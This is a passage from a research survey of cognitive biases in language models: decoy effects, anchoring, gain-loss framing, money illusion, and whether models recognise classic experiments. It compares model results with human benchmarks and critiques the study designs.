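
Jev came close to preserving the correct answer's probability, but it gave the original wording twice the probability of the paraphrase. Adding a paraphrase changed its top choice for about 15% of all banking queries, while the other kinds of addition changed it for 5% to 6%.

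The distortion also grew with the number of options. The odds between the correct answer and the rival typically shifted by a factor of about 1.3 with 4 options, and by a factor of nearly 3 with 255 options, most of them irrelevant. An agent that compares hundreds of search results is closer to the 255-option case than to a laboratory choice among three options.

### What a model should do with a decoy

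A model would show no attraction effect if it noticed the inferior option and discarded it before comparing the others. Models probably have more trouble ignoring a decoy than noticing it, since all of Buchanan and Foster's models preferred the better investment when one was clearly superior.

Getting better at noticing that the target beats the decoy could make a model more biased. Rafai and colleagues note that the attraction effect in people weakens when it is hard to see that one option beats another. One popular explanation is that people look for a choice they can justify, and beating the decoy on everything seems to justify choosing the target. If models also count this in the target's favour, the effect could grow as they improve and shrink only once they also learn to disregard the comparison.

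A more drastic remedy is to stop the model from comparing options. Rajput and colleagues asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each category and chose the category with the highest score. The influence of added options almost disappeared, but accuracy fell by 8.7 percentage points. With 128 options, Jev picked the right category 69% of the time this way, compared with 85% when it saw them as a list. Comparing options evidently helps the model find the right answer, so an agent that judged each option separately would avoid decoys but make more mistakes of other kinds.

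A defender of the artefact view could point out that a decoy may carry information, since a third product teaches someone who knows nothing about speakers what prices and battery lives are normal. But this information does not obviously favour the target. The $95 decoy costs $5.28 per hour of battery life, compared with $4 for the target and $3.43 for the competitor, so it makes both look cheap, especially the competitor. The range of products might also hint at what most customers want, since shops tend to stock what sells. But a seller who wants to promote the target can fake that hint by listing a product that nobody needs to buy.

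This defence is even weaker for the hiring experiment. The prompt gave both qualifications equal importance, so the models didn't need to infer how much each one mattered from the list of applicants. A weaker third applicant provides no information about the other two, unless the decoy is an old CV from the target, which would show how fast that candidate had gained experience. But nothing in the prompt suggested that the decoy and the target were the same person.

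A better defence is that the candidates were tied. If both qualifications matter equally, a candidate with 3 years of one and 6 of the other is as good as a candidate with 6 and 3, so an employer loses nothing if a decoy decides between them. A decoy changes fewer choices when the options are not tied. A push that raises an option's share from 50% to 60% would raise a 10% share only to about 14%. A decoy therefore usually does little harm to a user whose own values match the model's scores. But each changed choice moves a whole sale from the competitor's seller to the target's, which gives sellers a reason to add decoys. An agent could remove that incentive by breaking near-ties at random, or by asking the user whether battery life or price matters more.

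Researchers could test the information defence by telling the model that the seller added the third option to promote the target. A model that treats decoys as evidence should then stop favouring the target, so the defence would fail if the model still favoured it.

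## Whether an arbitrary number pulls a model's estimate

An agent often has to estimate something, such as what a used bicycle is worth or how much to offer for a flat, before it can choose. The pages it reads contain many irrelevant numbers, and any of these could act as an anchor, pulling the estimate towards it.

### The wheel of fortune

In Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 experiment, a wheel of fortune stopped at 10 for some participants and at 65 for others. Participants first judged whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among participants who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

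The anchoring index expresses this shift as a share of the distance between the two anchors:

anchoring index = (median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, this is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36. An agent that valued a bicycle at $240 after reading the number 100 and at $300 after reading 500 would score 60/400, or 0.15.

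The index comes from Jacowitz and Kahneman's *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995). *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which rebuilds the experiment for simulated participants, describes the design. First, 53 Berkeley students estimated 15 quantities without anchors. For each quantity, Jacowitz and Kahneman used the 15th and 85th percentiles of these estimates as low and high anchors for another 103 students. Estimates moved towards the anchors on all 15 quantities. The overall index was about 0.49, which Bose adopts as the human baseline. Unlike the number on the wheel, these anchors were plausible guesses and were not presented as random, so the students had some reason to take them seriously.

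### Six open models

Researchers can compute the probability that a model with public weights assigns to every possible estimate, whereas a person gives only one. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) used these probabilities to test six small and now old models. In the prompt, Valencia-Clavijo told each model that a roulette wheel had landed on 10 or 65, asked whether the true percentage was larger or smaller, and then asked for a best guess. He computed the probability of each answer from 0% to 100%, rescaled the 101 probabilities to sum to 1, and used them to calculate a weighted average of the answers.

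The original question about African countries served as a positive control, a test that should produce the effect if the method works. Valencia-Clavijo left it out of the overall results because the models may have read about the experiment in training. Five other questions asked about other groups of countries, such as Asian or French-speaking ones, in the same format. The table shows how many percentage points the average answer changed when the anchor rose from 10 to 65. On the original question, the same change in anchor raised people's median answer by 20 points.

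| Model | Original question | Five other questions, average | Five other questions, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 26.8 | 24.1 | 13.7 to 33.7 |
| Falcon-RW-1B | 11.9 | 20.7 | 13.2 to 29.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 62.8 | 15.1 | −5.9 to 46.2 |
| GPT-2 | 4.9 | 11.1 | 5.1 to 13.4 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 10.5 | 7.8 | 4.6 to 9.9 |
| Phi-2 | 9.5 | 6.1 | 1.5 to 12.1 |

Dividing these shifts by 55 gives anchoring indices. On the five other questions, the average index ranges from 0.11 for Phi-2 to 0.44 for Gemma-2B. On the famous question, Llama-2-7B's average answer rose from 0.1% to 63%, for an index above 1. An experimenter who tested only that question would have concluded that, compared with people, Llama was three times as susceptible and GPT-2 only a quarter as susceptible.

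Valencia-Clavijo also repeated the five questions with other pairs of anchors, such as 35 and 90. Across both sets, the higher anchor produced the higher average answer in 58 of 60 comparisons. Recall of the published result probably doesn't fully explain this, although the new questions closely resemble the old one.

A second analysis measured how much the number itself contributes. Valencia-Clavijo split the prompt into four parts (the scene with the wheel, the number, the comparison question and the request for an estimate) and ran all 16 combinations of them. The number's contribution, called its Banzhaf value, is the average change in the log-probability of an answer from adding the number to each combination of the other parts. In Gemma-2B, the high number usually contributed more than the low one. In GPT-Neo-125M it usually contributed less, even though the estimates still rose. Contributions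 and estimates can move in opposite directions because Valencia-Clavijo averaged the values over all 101 answers. The average largely reflects whether the number makes the model more likely to reply with a percentage of any size, and it can miss a shift from small percentages to large ones.

### Larger models against the human benchmark

In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), Lou and Sun tested three GPT models on questions that other researchers had already asked people. They report an average anchoring index of about 0.45 for GPT-4 and 0.61 for the human participants.

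*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven models on 60 new questions. One question asked whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, then how many it has. Each model answered every question 100 times with a high anchor and 100 times with a low one, except Qwen3, which gave fewer answers because of the cost. The average anchoring index, where a higher score means a stronger pull toward the anchor, ranged from 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.62 for a small Llama model, with GPT-4o at 0.34. Huang and colleagues put the usual human range at 0.4 to 0.6.

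Models and people are about equally susceptible by this measure. But Huang and colleagues ignored the sign of the index on each question, so an estimate that moved away from the anchor still counted as anchoring. This inflates the averages, probably more for the models whose answers were most erratic.

### Confidence

Anchors affect a model most when it is unsure. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, summarise an earlier experiment by Owusu and Feldman in which models could resist an anchor when they were confidently wrong, while models with low confidence were swayed even when they were right.

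The way a model's scores become probabilities may explain this. If an anchor adds one point to the score of the nearest answer, and the temperature is 1, a model that gave 95% to a wrong answer and 5% to the answer nearest the anchor would still give the wrong one 87%. A model that gave 55% to the right answer and 45% to the one nearest the anchor would then give the right one only 31%, so it would usually choose the other. In this calculation, the anchor's effect depends only on the starting probabilities, whether or not the original answer was right.

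A model's accuracy on general knowledge is a poor predictor of how easily an arbitrary number will shift its estimates. The estimates people delegate to models also tend to concern things no model can be sure about, such as the value of a particular used bicycle.

### Where the effect travels inside a model

Huang and colleagues used activation patching on Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the model on an anchored question and stored its internal states, the values that each layer computes for each word. They then ran it again with random noise added to the key words, including the anchor, which disturbed the answer. They repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring the stored state for one word at one layer. The closer the answer came to the original, the more that state must have mattered.

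The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" affected the estimate, but only in the layers before the middle of the model, and no more than the words naming the subject of the question. The model's own first reply, "Higher" or "Lower", had almost no effect. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow, though they traced it on only ten questions in one model.

Owusu and colleagues used 100 estimation questions, each with nine answer options. In one, the correct answer is 27 days and the anchors are 15 and 49. The anchor appeared in a sentence about a slot machine, and a control prompt had a string of Xs in its place. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. On average, all four models' answers shifted towards the anchor, whether it was low or high. Because the options spanned the range between the anchors, the shifts correspond to an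 index of roughly 0.34 for the tuned Qwen model, 0.25 for the base version and just under 0.1 for both Llama models. Since the base models also shifted, instruction tuning cannot be the only source of anchoring, although it may have strengthened the effect in Qwen.

To find the parts responsible, Owusu and colleagues treated each model as a network of connected components. They estimated how much each part's response to the anchor affected the model's preference between the correct option and the anchor's option, then ranked the parts. To check the ranking, they kept the top-ranked parts at their values from the control run and replaced all other values with those from the anchored run. If the top-ranked parts are responsible for the effect, the model should answer as if the anchor were not there.

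Each ranking received a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores when fewer parts were needed to remove the effect. The best method for ranking connections scored 0.92 to 0.97, while no ranking of whole components scored above 0.72. Connections have an advantage because they are a finer unit, but the result still suggests that removing one or two biased components would not eliminate anchoring in these models.

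Low and high anchors affected estimates through largely the same connections. About two thirds of the top 5% of connections were the same for both, and those found with one kind of anchor removed most of the effect of the other. Connections transferred less reliably between base and tuned models. For low anchors in the base Qwen model, its own top 5% of connections removed 92% of the effect, while the top 5% from the tuned version removed only 29%. A fix that works on a base model may therefore fail after tuning.

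In the two Llama models, the anchoring effect was mainly in the earlier layers, as Huang and colleagues found, but in the Qwen models it was in the middle and later layers. The shallow-layer pattern may therefore be a feature of the Llama models, not of anchoring in general.

The multiple-choice format limits what these results show about agents. The slot machine's number also appeared among the nine options, which may have made it easier for a model to match the two. The results also depended on the number of options. The tuned Qwen model's answers shifted in the expected direction for both anchors on 66% of questions with nine options, but on only 2% with two.

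### Haggling over a price

Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had pairs of models bargain over 161 items from Craigslist listings. Each side had a target price. In one condition, the researchers instructed the seller to open above its target. In another, they also warned the buyer that the seller would use this tactic. Each condition had 322 negotiations.

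The table converts the reported scores into the average rise in the agreed price, compared with negotiations without the tactic. It gives the rise as a share of the gap between the two target prices.

| Model on both sides | Seller opens high | Seller opens high, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 38% | 29% |
| Llama 3 | 44% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 | 29% | 15% |

In one negotiation over an apartment, the seller's target was $2,550 and the buyer's was $1,530. Without the anchoring tactic, the seller opened at $2,550 and the two GPT-4o agents settled at $2,150. With it, the seller opened at $2,750 and they settled at $2,450, yet the buyer rated the process more positively on a satisfaction questionnaire after this worse deal. Takenami and colleagues found higher buyer satisfaction with the tactic in 32 of the 50 pairs of GPT-4o negotiations that they read closely, although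 the tactic had raised the price. An agent's own account of how well it bargained is therefore not a reliable guide for its user.

Takenami and colleagues also tried two reasoning models as buyers. Without a warning, OpenAI's o1 lost about as much to the tactic as GPT-4o did. A warning halved o1's loss to 14% of the gap. QwQ, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5, lost 18% of the gap without a warning and nothing on average with one.

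The experiment does not isolate the effect of the opening number. In the apartment example, the opening price rose by $200 and the final price by $300. If anchoring alone caused this, the final price would have moved 1.5 times as much as the anchor, an index of 1.5. The instruction to use the tactic may also have made the seller bargain harder after the first offer. A cleaner test would fix the seller's later offers in advance and vary only the first.

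A seller's opening price also differs from a number on a wheel because it is normally some evidence of what the seller will accept. A buyer that has not heard about the tactic therefore has some reason to offer more when the opening price is high.

### When moving towards the number is correct

The artefact view's main objection to anchoring experiments is that a number can be evidence about the answer. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief, specifies how far that evidence should move an estimate.

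Suppose an agent thinks that a used camera is worth $200 and that its estimate is typically off by $40. It then reads that a similar camera sold for $320, and knows that such sale prices are typically off by $80. If the two errors are independent and follow bell curves, the sale price deserves this weight:

weight = (error of own estimate)² / [(error of own estimate)² + (error of new number)²] = 40² / (40² + 80²) = 0.2

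The revised estimate is 200 + 0.2 × (320 − 200) = $224. If the similar camera had sold for $80 instead, the revised estimate would be $176. The anchoring index is (224 − 176) / (320 − 80) = 0.2, the same as the weight, and none of it reflects bias.

The correct index therefore depends on what the agent already knows and on where the number came from.

| Typical error of the agent's own estimate | New number | Correct anchoring index |
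|---|---|---|
| $40 | Price of a similar camera, typically off by $80 | 0.2 |
| $160 | Price of a similar camera, typically off by $80 | 0.8 |
| None, because it knows the value | Price of a similar camera, typically off by $80 | 0 |
| $160 | Last digits of an order code | 0 |

The digits of an order code do not depend on what the camera is worth, so they should not affect the agent's estimate, however unsure it is. Even an index of 0.05 is therefore a mistake when the number is an order code, though an index of 0.8 can be correct when the number is informative about the camera's value.

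The first three rows explain some results that look like bias. Bose found no anchoring on known facts and almost total anchoring on invented quantities, which is how a sensible estimator would behave if the number were informative. The anchors in the fjord experiment were also informative. Huang and colleagues set the anchors for their comparison questions between half and twice the true value, so a model that did not know the answer would often have improved its estimate by moving towards the anchor. Even the human benchmark of 0.49 is close to the 0.5 that Bayes' rule gives for someone who trusts the number as much as their own guess.

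The objection has much less force when the number is visibly random. Chapman and Johnson (2000), in *Incorporating the Irrelevant*, recommend such anchors for this reason. They describe an experiment in which researchers asked people when Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe, using an anchor taken from each person's phone number. In two of their own earlier experiments, random anchors swayed even participants who said the anchor was uninformative. Warnings did not help people resist the anchor, and paying them for accuracy helped little if at all.

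Small open models make the same mistake, since numbers from a roulette wheel or a slot machine have no bearing on the answer. Valencia-Clavijo's prompt also included a question about whether the percentage was larger or smaller than the number, which might suggest that the person asking considered the number relevant. Chapman and Johnson discuss this explanation for people. It does not apply to the slot-machine prompts of Owusu and colleagues, which included the number but no question about it.

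One sentence was enough to shift those models' answers. People seem to need much more exposure when they aren't asked a comparison question. In a 1996 experiment that Chapman and Johnson describe, five pages of calculations with large numbers raised people's later estimates of cancer rates, but one page did not. This difference favours the machine-specific view, though the models, unlike the people, saw the anchor listed as one of nine possible answers.

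Larger models appear better at ignoring random numbers. Huang and colleagues also placed unrelated statements before questions, such as one about a slot machine stopping on 114 before a question about a pelican's weight. GPT-4o showed a clear effect on 13% of these questions, compared with 37% of those that asked the model to compare the answer with the anchor. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 15% and 32%. The two tests used different questions and thresholds, so the comparison is only rough. Lou and Sun found no consistent effect when a hint was irrelevant to the question.

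Random numbers may still somewhat influence current systems. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities, on a shoplifting case that began with the sum of two dice. Jev's sentencing judgements shifted in the same direction as those of experienced legal professionals in a well-known 2006 dice experiment. Jev also answered nine trick questions, designed to tempt people into a quick mistake, 500 times each and was right every time. A model that avoids intuitive errors evidently won't always ignore an irrelevant number.

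The best test would keep the question and the number the same and change only the number's source. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) sets out such a design for 50 factual questions. The anchors are the true value multiplied or divided by 1.5. One version of the prompt attributes them to an unrelated random-number generator, and the other to a reliable reference source. A model unsure of the answer should move its estimate towards the reference source's number and ignore the generator's. If it moves equally far towards both, the shift towards the random number, at least, is bias. A model that knows the answer can reasonably ignore both, so the design is most informative on questions the model cannot answer from memory.

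## Whether wording changes the choice, and whether the model recognises the experiment

Sellers, doctors and fund managers can describe the same outcome as a gain or a loss, and an agent has to decide from whichever description it finds. The best-known test of whether the description matters is the disease problem, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. It is so famous that discussions of it probably appear many times in every large language model's training data. Researchers who use it or a similar problem therefore have to show both that the wording changes a model's choice and that the model isn't reproducing a result from its training data.

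### The disease problem

Participants read about an outbreak that threatens to kill 600 people and choose between two programmes to fight it. Some see the outcomes described as lives saved and others as deaths.

| Wording | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 200 people are saved | 1-in-3 chance that all 600 are saved, otherwise nobody is |
| Loss | 400 people die | 1-in-3 chance that nobody dies, otherwise all 600 do |

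Both versions of the sure option leave 200 people alive and 400 dead. Both versions of the gamble leave 600 people alive with probability 1/3 and none with probability 2/3, so the average number of survivors is 1/3 × 600 = 200. A person may reasonably prefer either option, but should prefer the same one under both wordings. But most people take the sure option when they read about lives saved and gamble when they read about deaths. Bose puts the difference in the share choosing the sure option at about 50 percentage points.

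The wordings are equivalent only if readers fill in what each leaves out. "200 people are saved" omits the other 400, and a reader could take it to mean that at least 200 will live. "400 people die" could likewise mean that at least 400 will die. Someone who reads both sentences this way has a good reason to like the sure option more when it is described in terms of lives saved.

### Framing effects in language models

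An early test, *Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs* (Echterhoff, Liu and colleagues, 2024), used new prompts about university admissions instead of the disease problem, to reduce the risk that the prompts were in the models' training data. The model played an admissions officer and read one student's profile at a time. GPT-4 admitted 37.5% of students when asked whether it would admit them, and 78% when asked whether it would reject them.

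This looks like a large framing effect, but GPT-4 may simply have tended to answer no. It said no to 62.5% of students under one question and 78% under the other, so it must have said no to both for at least 40% of them. GPT-3.5 tended to answer yes, and its admission rate fell from 68.5% to 52% when the question was about rejection. The human disease problem has no equivalent to a tendency to answer yes or no.

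*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) reused the structure of the disease problem with somewhat newer models. The scenarios covered an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire, each in both gain and loss wordings. One option always saved a third of what was at risk, and the other saved either everything or nothing. In some runs the model saw only the scenario, and in others it could first read up to four cards with details such as the cost, timing and reliability of each option.

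| Model | Sure option, gain wording | Sure option, loss wording | Gap in points | Gap with up to four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 7 |

Without cards, all six models shifted in the human direction, four of them by more than the human benchmark of 50 points. That benchmark may not suit this material, because when Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the scenarios to 198 students, the gap was only 19 points in decisions made after opening at most one card. The students saw the outbreak and the fund only as gains and the other topics only as losses, so this isn't a clean comparison either.

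The cards reduced the gap in five of the six models, but may not have made those models less sensitive to wording. Most of the details counted against the gamble, so they would have pushed a model that gambled under the loss wording back towards the sure option.

For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the remaining gap came from one sentence, "400 people will die for certain". With cards, these models chose the sure option in 73% and 66% of runs containing that sentence, respectively, and in at least 96% of runs with any other scenario. The sentence is almost a quotation from the disease problem, so the models may have been following a familiar pattern. It is also the only one of the eight versions that mentions deaths, which could have affected the choices in some other way. Chandramouli and Gernand did not test these explanations.

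*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) described a single risky action, such as a treatment or an investment, and gave either the chance of a good outcome or the chance of not getting it. A 60% chance of success leaves exactly a 40% chance of no success, so an incomplete description cannot explain the results. The researchers wrote 240 new scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes, used four probabilities for each, and asked seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to answer yes, no or uncertain.

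The recommendation changed with the wording in 32% of cases. The figure was 63% for GPT-4o mini, 33% for GPT-5 and about 22% for a version of Qwen, the lowest of any model. The models switched directly between "yes" and "no" in fewer than 1% of cases. Most changes were from "uncertain" to "no" or from "yes" to "uncertain" when the prompt gave the chance of failure. Loss wording therefore made the models more cautious, whereas in the disease problem it makes people more likely to gamble. The difference makes sense because these prompts describe only the risky action negatively, while the disease problem describes both options negatively.

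Zhang and colleagues also checked that the effect was more than noise. They rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a conversational style and ran each prompt three times on three of the models. Answers differed 7% of the time between repeats of the same prompt and 34% of the time between gain and loss versions. When the prompt stated both probabilities, the difference between versions fell to 7%. Software around an agent could add both probabilities before the model reads a page. The effect on purchases is harder to predict, since an agent at a checkout must either buy or not and cannot answer "uncertain".

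Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, tested far more models, 82 from 11 families, but their two wordings are less clearly equivalent. In their scenario, everyone alive votes for A or B. People who choose A always survive, while people who choose B die if B gets less than half the votes. One prompt describes the outcome for the model itself, which survives if it chooses A and dies if it chooses B and too few others do. The other prompt describes the outcomes for the groups, with B's voters dying if A wins a majority and everyone surviving if B wins one.

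Each model answered each prompt 20 times without communicating with the others. The models chose B in 4.3% of answers to the first prompt and 68.8% of answers to the second. Mistral's models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while the share for DeepSeek's models rose only from 25% to 35%.

These shifts are large, but the two prompts omit different parts of the rules. Only the prompt about the model itself states that A is safe whatever others do, and only the prompt about the groups states that a majority for B saves everyone. The models may have responded more to these facts than to the tone. Both prompts would have to state every outcome to isolate the effect of tone.

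Spelling out an implication of the rules can change a model's choices even when the task has a known best answer. In *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026), models ranked schools under a procedure in which an honest ranking is always the best strategy. The average error in their rankings fell from 4.2% to 0.2% when the prompt explained that a rejected application moves on to the next choice, which already follows from the rules.

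### Money illusion in recent models

The same facts about money can also be worded in nominal terms (face value) or real terms (what the money can buy). People often judge a sum by its nominal value instead of its real value, a mistake economists call money illusion. In *Money Illusion in Large Language Models*, Ciganovic, Macchitella and Panaccione (2025) gave six models the questions from a 1997 study by Shafir, Diamond and Tversky. The models were GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each model answered every question ten times, giving 60 answers per question.

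In one question, Ann gets a 2% raise in a year without inflation, while Barbara gets 5% in a year with 4% inflation. Ann's buying power rises more, although her raise is smaller. In another, three people each sell a house they bought for $200,000. Adam gets $154,000, but prices have fallen by 25%, so $150,000 now buys what $200,000 used to. Carl gets $246,000 after 25% inflation, slightly less than the $250,000 he needs to break even.

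| Question | Answer based on real value | Models | People in 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is better off in economic terms? | Ann | 98% | 71% |
| Who is happier? | Ann | 47% | 36% |
| Who is more likely to leave for another job? | Barbara | 82% | 35% |
| Who made the best house deal? | Adam | 98% | 37% |
| All prices and pay rise 25%. Are you more or less likely to buy an armchair? | The same | 67% | 55% |

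The models were clearly less prone to money illusion than people when the question had a definite economic answer. One exception was a question about reselling books, where 77% of their answers followed the nominal profit, close to the 87% among people. A model that expects Barbara to be happier may be correctly predicting that she will look at the size of the raise, so the result on happiness is not evidence of a bias.

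Only one of the problems changes the wording while keeping the choice the same. A seller of computers, now priced at $1,000, can agree to sell them in two years at either a fixed price of $1,200 or the market price at that time. The market price protects the seller's real profit, because costs rise with inflation too. When the description included this point, the models chose the market price in all 60 answers. When it instead presented $1,200 as the certain option, they chose the market price in only 60% of answers. Among people, the share choosing the market price fell from 81% to 59%. The wording therefore shifted the models' choices by 40 percentage points and people's by 22, even though the models did better than people on most of the other questions.

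Ciganovic and colleagues used the original wording, names and amounts, and some of the models' answers identified the question as an example of money illusion or mentioned the 1997 study. The models may therefore have performed well partly because they recognised the question.

### What happens when the prompt names the experiment

Bose's benchmark separates recognition from a standing bias better than any other experiment discussed here. It runs each classic experiment with a named prompt, which tells the model what is being studied (anchoring bias, for example), and an unnamed prompt, which presents the same task as routine work. Each experiment also has a textbook version, which keeps the original material, and an invented version, which keeps the structure but changes the details, such as replacing the disease with a fictional logistics failure. An effect that appears only with the named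 prompt isn't a standing habit of the model, and if an effect disappears on invented content, the model was probably recalling the original.

One experiment tests the sunk cost effect, the tendency to continue a failing project because of money already spent. Another tests conformity, the tendency to follow a group. Solomon Asch studied conformity by asking people to match the lengths of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. In Bose's version, five scripted agents write the wrong answer into a shared transcript before the model replies.

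The table gives the results for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Framing and sunk cost are measured as differences in percentage points, anchoring by the anchoring index, and conformity by how often the person or model followed the group when the group was wrong.

| Effect | People | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 50 | 2 | 62 | 2 | 79 |
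| Anchoring | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Sunk cost | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conformity | 37% | 0% | 83% | 0% | 39% |

Conformity is the clearest case of an effect that depends on naming the experiment. When the model followed the group, it stated the correct answer before giving the group's, so it had not misjudged the lines. Two Llama models almost never conformed, whether or not the experiment was named. But naming the experiment may do more than help a model recognise it, because telling a model that it is a participant in a replication of Asch's conformity experiment comes close to asking it to conform. Bose proposes giving the task a wrong name as a control. If the model then behaves as that name suggests, it is following the name and has not recognised the task.

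The framing result is harder to interpret. The effect was larger on the invented scenario than on the disease problem, the opposite of what we would expect if the model were recalling the published percentages. Bose suggests that the model may have learned a general pattern, that participants in framing experiments respond to the wording, and applied it more freely where it remembered no specific answer. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* describes replication work consistent with such a pattern, in which models often produced larger effects than people did, and significant effects where the original experiments had found none.

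Wording may still influence gpt-oss-120B despite the near-zero framing effect in unnamed prompts, because the model chose the sure option almost every time under both wordings, which left little room for a difference. The six models tested by Chandramouli and Gernand had no such strong preference under the loss wording, and they showed large gaps between wordings even though their prompts only described the scenario. The type of model may also matter. Gpt-oss-120B is a reasoning model, and Chandramouli and Gernand cite an experiment in which reasoning models, unlike conversational ones, were largely insensitive to this kind of framing.

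Anchoring depended on what the model knew, and the name made almost no difference. Adopting the anchor may have been sensible for the invented quantities, but the model differed from people in showing no partial shift towards the anchor. People make such shifts when they half know an answer, though Bose did not include questions that the model half knew.

The sunk cost effect did not appear under any prompt. The right answer was fairly obvious, because the prompts described the project's prospects as poor and abandoning it as more cost-effective. A vaguer description of the project would be a harder test.

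A fifth experiment tested whether the model would favour its own group when it divided points between two arbitrary groups. Without a persona, the model refused to answer 10% to 24% of the time, depending on the condition, so the remaining answers are hard to compare. Bose's software at first recorded these refusals as unreadable replies because it did not recognise the curly apostrophes in them.

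One sentence about the model's character changed several of these results. In some runs, Bose told the model that it was sceptical, independent-minded and comfortable disagreeing with others. This eliminated conformity and reversed the named framing effect, to −32 points on the disease problem and −46 on the invented scenario. When the sentence instead described the model as warm and cooperative, the larger Llama model followed the group in 46% of named textbook trials but only 4% of invented ones, as would be expected if it remembered Asch's experiment. Gpt-oss-120B's rate fell only from 97% to 86%. Developers may well include such a sentence in an agent's instructions, so a bias test on the bare model may not show how the product behaves.

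The benchmark's 41,904 trials cover a narrow range of conditions. Bose, its only author, ran every experiment except conformity on a single model. Each type of content used one fixed scenario or set of materials, so the larger framing effect on invented content could be specific to the logistics story. The distinction between named and unnamed prompts is valuable, but other researchers still need to test it on more models.

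### How much depends on the phrasing

Ordinary rephrasing of a prompt can matter almost as much as naming the experiment in it. Chandramouli and Gernand wrote two paraphrases of each scenario, keeping the numbers and the gain or loss wording the same. Without cards, the framing gap differed by 7 to 50 points across the original and its two paraphrases, depending on the model.

In Pagliaro's tests of eight models, which Bose summarises, phrasing likewise added more uncertainty than chance did for most biases. This can overturn a conclusion. Suppose an experimenter tests a bias with five phrasings, collects 1,000 answers per condition across all five, and finds effects of 0, 5, 10, 15 and 30 points, an average of 12. Treating every answer as an independent observation gives a margin of error of at most about 4 points, so the effect looks certain. But if the five phrasings are treated as a sample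 of all the ways to ask the question, the margin is about 14 points, and the average effect could be zero.

Many effects in Pagliaro's data failed this kind of stricter test, but some findings agree with Bose's. Sunk cost effects were weak or negligible in all eight models, and anchoring was weak on factual quantities.

### Which results hold up

The shifts that Zhang and colleagues found are the most secure of the framing results. They appeared in all seven models, on new scenarios and without any mention of an experiment, and they were well above the noise where the researchers tested paraphrases and repeats. Recall of the disease problem cannot easily explain them, particularly since the loss wording made the models more cautious instead of more willing to gamble. Results on the disease problem itself are less secure. Models that answer directly usually show the human pattern, but its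 size varies greatly with the phrasing, and part of it may come from familiarity with the problem.

The voting result holds across many model families but comes from only one pair of prompts. The good results on money illusion still need to be repeated with new stories and amounts. gpt-oss-120B conformed only when the prompt named the experiment. These findings support the view that effects in particular experiments are artefacts, but not the broader claim that models show framing effects only because they recognise a test.

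A sound test would use many independently written scenarios, each in several phrasings, and the experimenter would treat the scenarios as the sample when calculating the margin of error. Both wordings would state the same outcomes in full. The experimenter would repeat identical prompts to measure noise, count refusals separately, and choose options between which the model is nearly undecided, so that a change in wording could shift its choice. Human participants would answer the same questions, because human answers to the original disease problem are weak evidence of how people would respond to a new scenario.

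The test would also check directly whether the model recognises the experiment. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) asks each model in a separate session whether it can name the experiment from its instructions. Other runs name the experiment in the prompt, as Bose's do, which shows how the model behaves when it has been told which experiment it is in.

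Bin Tareaf's most useful idea is to change a game's payoffs so that repeating the well-known result no longer earns the most points. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People reject about 16% of offers. Bin Tareaf gave the responder 40 points for rejecting, so rejecting any offer below 40 earns more than accepting it. Of twelve open models, only the one trained to reason began accepting offers at the right threshold.

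The same approach would work for the disease problem. An experimenter could cut the gamble's chance of success from 1 in 3 to 1 in 12, so that it saves 50 people on average while the sure option still saves 200. Under the loss wording, a model that compares the outcomes should then gamble much less often, while one that repeats the familiar answer would gamble about as often as before.

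## Whether the order of options decides the choice

Reordering a list changes even less than rewording it, since every word stays the same, but people still respond to order. Shoppers tend to read a results page from the top and pay less attention further down, and *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (2026) notes that designers assume this when they build search pages.

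Position bias is the hardest bias to explain as inherited from people because it differs between models. Some favour the first option, some the last and some one in the middle. Also, the text that models learn from often records what people bought, but rarely where it appeared on the screen.

### A shop with eight products

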